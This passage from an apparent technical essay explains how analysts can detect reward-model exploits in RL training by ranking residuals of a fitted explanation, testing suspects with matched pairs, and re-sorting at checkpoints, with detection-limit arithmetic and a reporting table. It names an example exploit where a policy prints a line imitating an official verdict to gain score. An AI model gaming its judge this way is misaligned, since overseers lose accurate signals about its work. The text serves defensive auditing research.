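|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| 3 | about 14th | 1st | 1st |
| 2 | about 230th | 1st | 1st |
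| 1 | about 1,600th | about 130th | 1st |
| 0.5 | about 3,100th | about 1,300th | about 130th |

With a bonus of 5, the exploit is easy to find even without an explanation. When the bonus is smaller, an explanation with a high R squared makes the exploit much easier to find, because it removes the ordinary variation that would otherwise hide it. The analyst gets this benefit only by examining the residuals.

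Reading the attempts takes the most time. An analyst who spends five minutes on each of the top 100 needs about eight hours, and in a typical successful audit 99 of them are noise. Real residuals also include more extreme values than the normal distribution assumed here would predict, so harmless oddities will often outrank a modest exploit. Once the analyst suspects a particular exploit, matched pairs can test it quickly. If the exploit is a printed line that looks like an official verdict, the analyst can add the line to 20 honest programs and see whether each gains about 5 points.

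If the first sample happens to contain no exploits, later checkpoints will probably reveal them. Under plain gradient training, the exploit takes about 2,000 units of time to reach half of all attempts. If an analyst collected 10,000 attempts every 100 units, the first ten samples, all from the first half of the run, would contain about 13 exploits in total, so missing all of them by chance is very unlikely. About 100 units before the exploit reaches half of all attempts, it appears in 0.2% of them. If ordinary quality varies as much as before, R squared has fallen only from 80% to 76%, which an analyst could easily dismiss. But the 20 or so largest residuals in that sample would nearly all be exploits. Sorting the residuals again at each checkpoint is therefore a far more sensitive way to detect the exploit than tracking R squared.

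### What to report beside R squared

Five further entries would let a reader judge how hard anyone looked for exceptions, which an R squared of 80% or 99% doesn't show. The table shows these entries for an audit of the running example in which the first sample happened to contain no exploit.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Samples used | 10,000 attempts by the base policy on the training prompts, separate from those used to fit the explanation |
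| Largest residuals | The top 100, with their texts; the largest is 1.7 and no pattern is apparent |
| Smallest frequency and bonus detectable | 3 in 10,000 attempts, with a bonus of 1.8 |
| Fit under the trained policy | The original explanation's R squared at each checkpoint, with the average and variance of the residuals |
| Number of training attempts | 10 million |

The detection limit depends on how often an exploit occurs and how large its bonus is. By the 3/n rule, an exploit that occurs in 3 of every 10,000 attempts has a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. For a single exploit to have a 95% chance of ranking in the top 100, its bonus must be about four times the standard deviation of the residuals, which is 0.45 here. The limit also assumes that the reader recognises the exploit when they see it, and only a test with planted exploits can measure how often that happens.

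Whether this limit is low enough depends on the number of training attempts. An exploit at the limit would occur about 3,000 times in a run of 10 million attempts, even if training never made it more common. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded examples. That range may not apply elsewhere, but an analyst who wanted to keep the expected number below 234 would need about 130,000 clean attempts. The policy would have to produce, and the judge score, 13 times as many attempts, but the analyst could still read only the top 100. The smallest detectable bonus would rise only from 1.8 to about 2.2.
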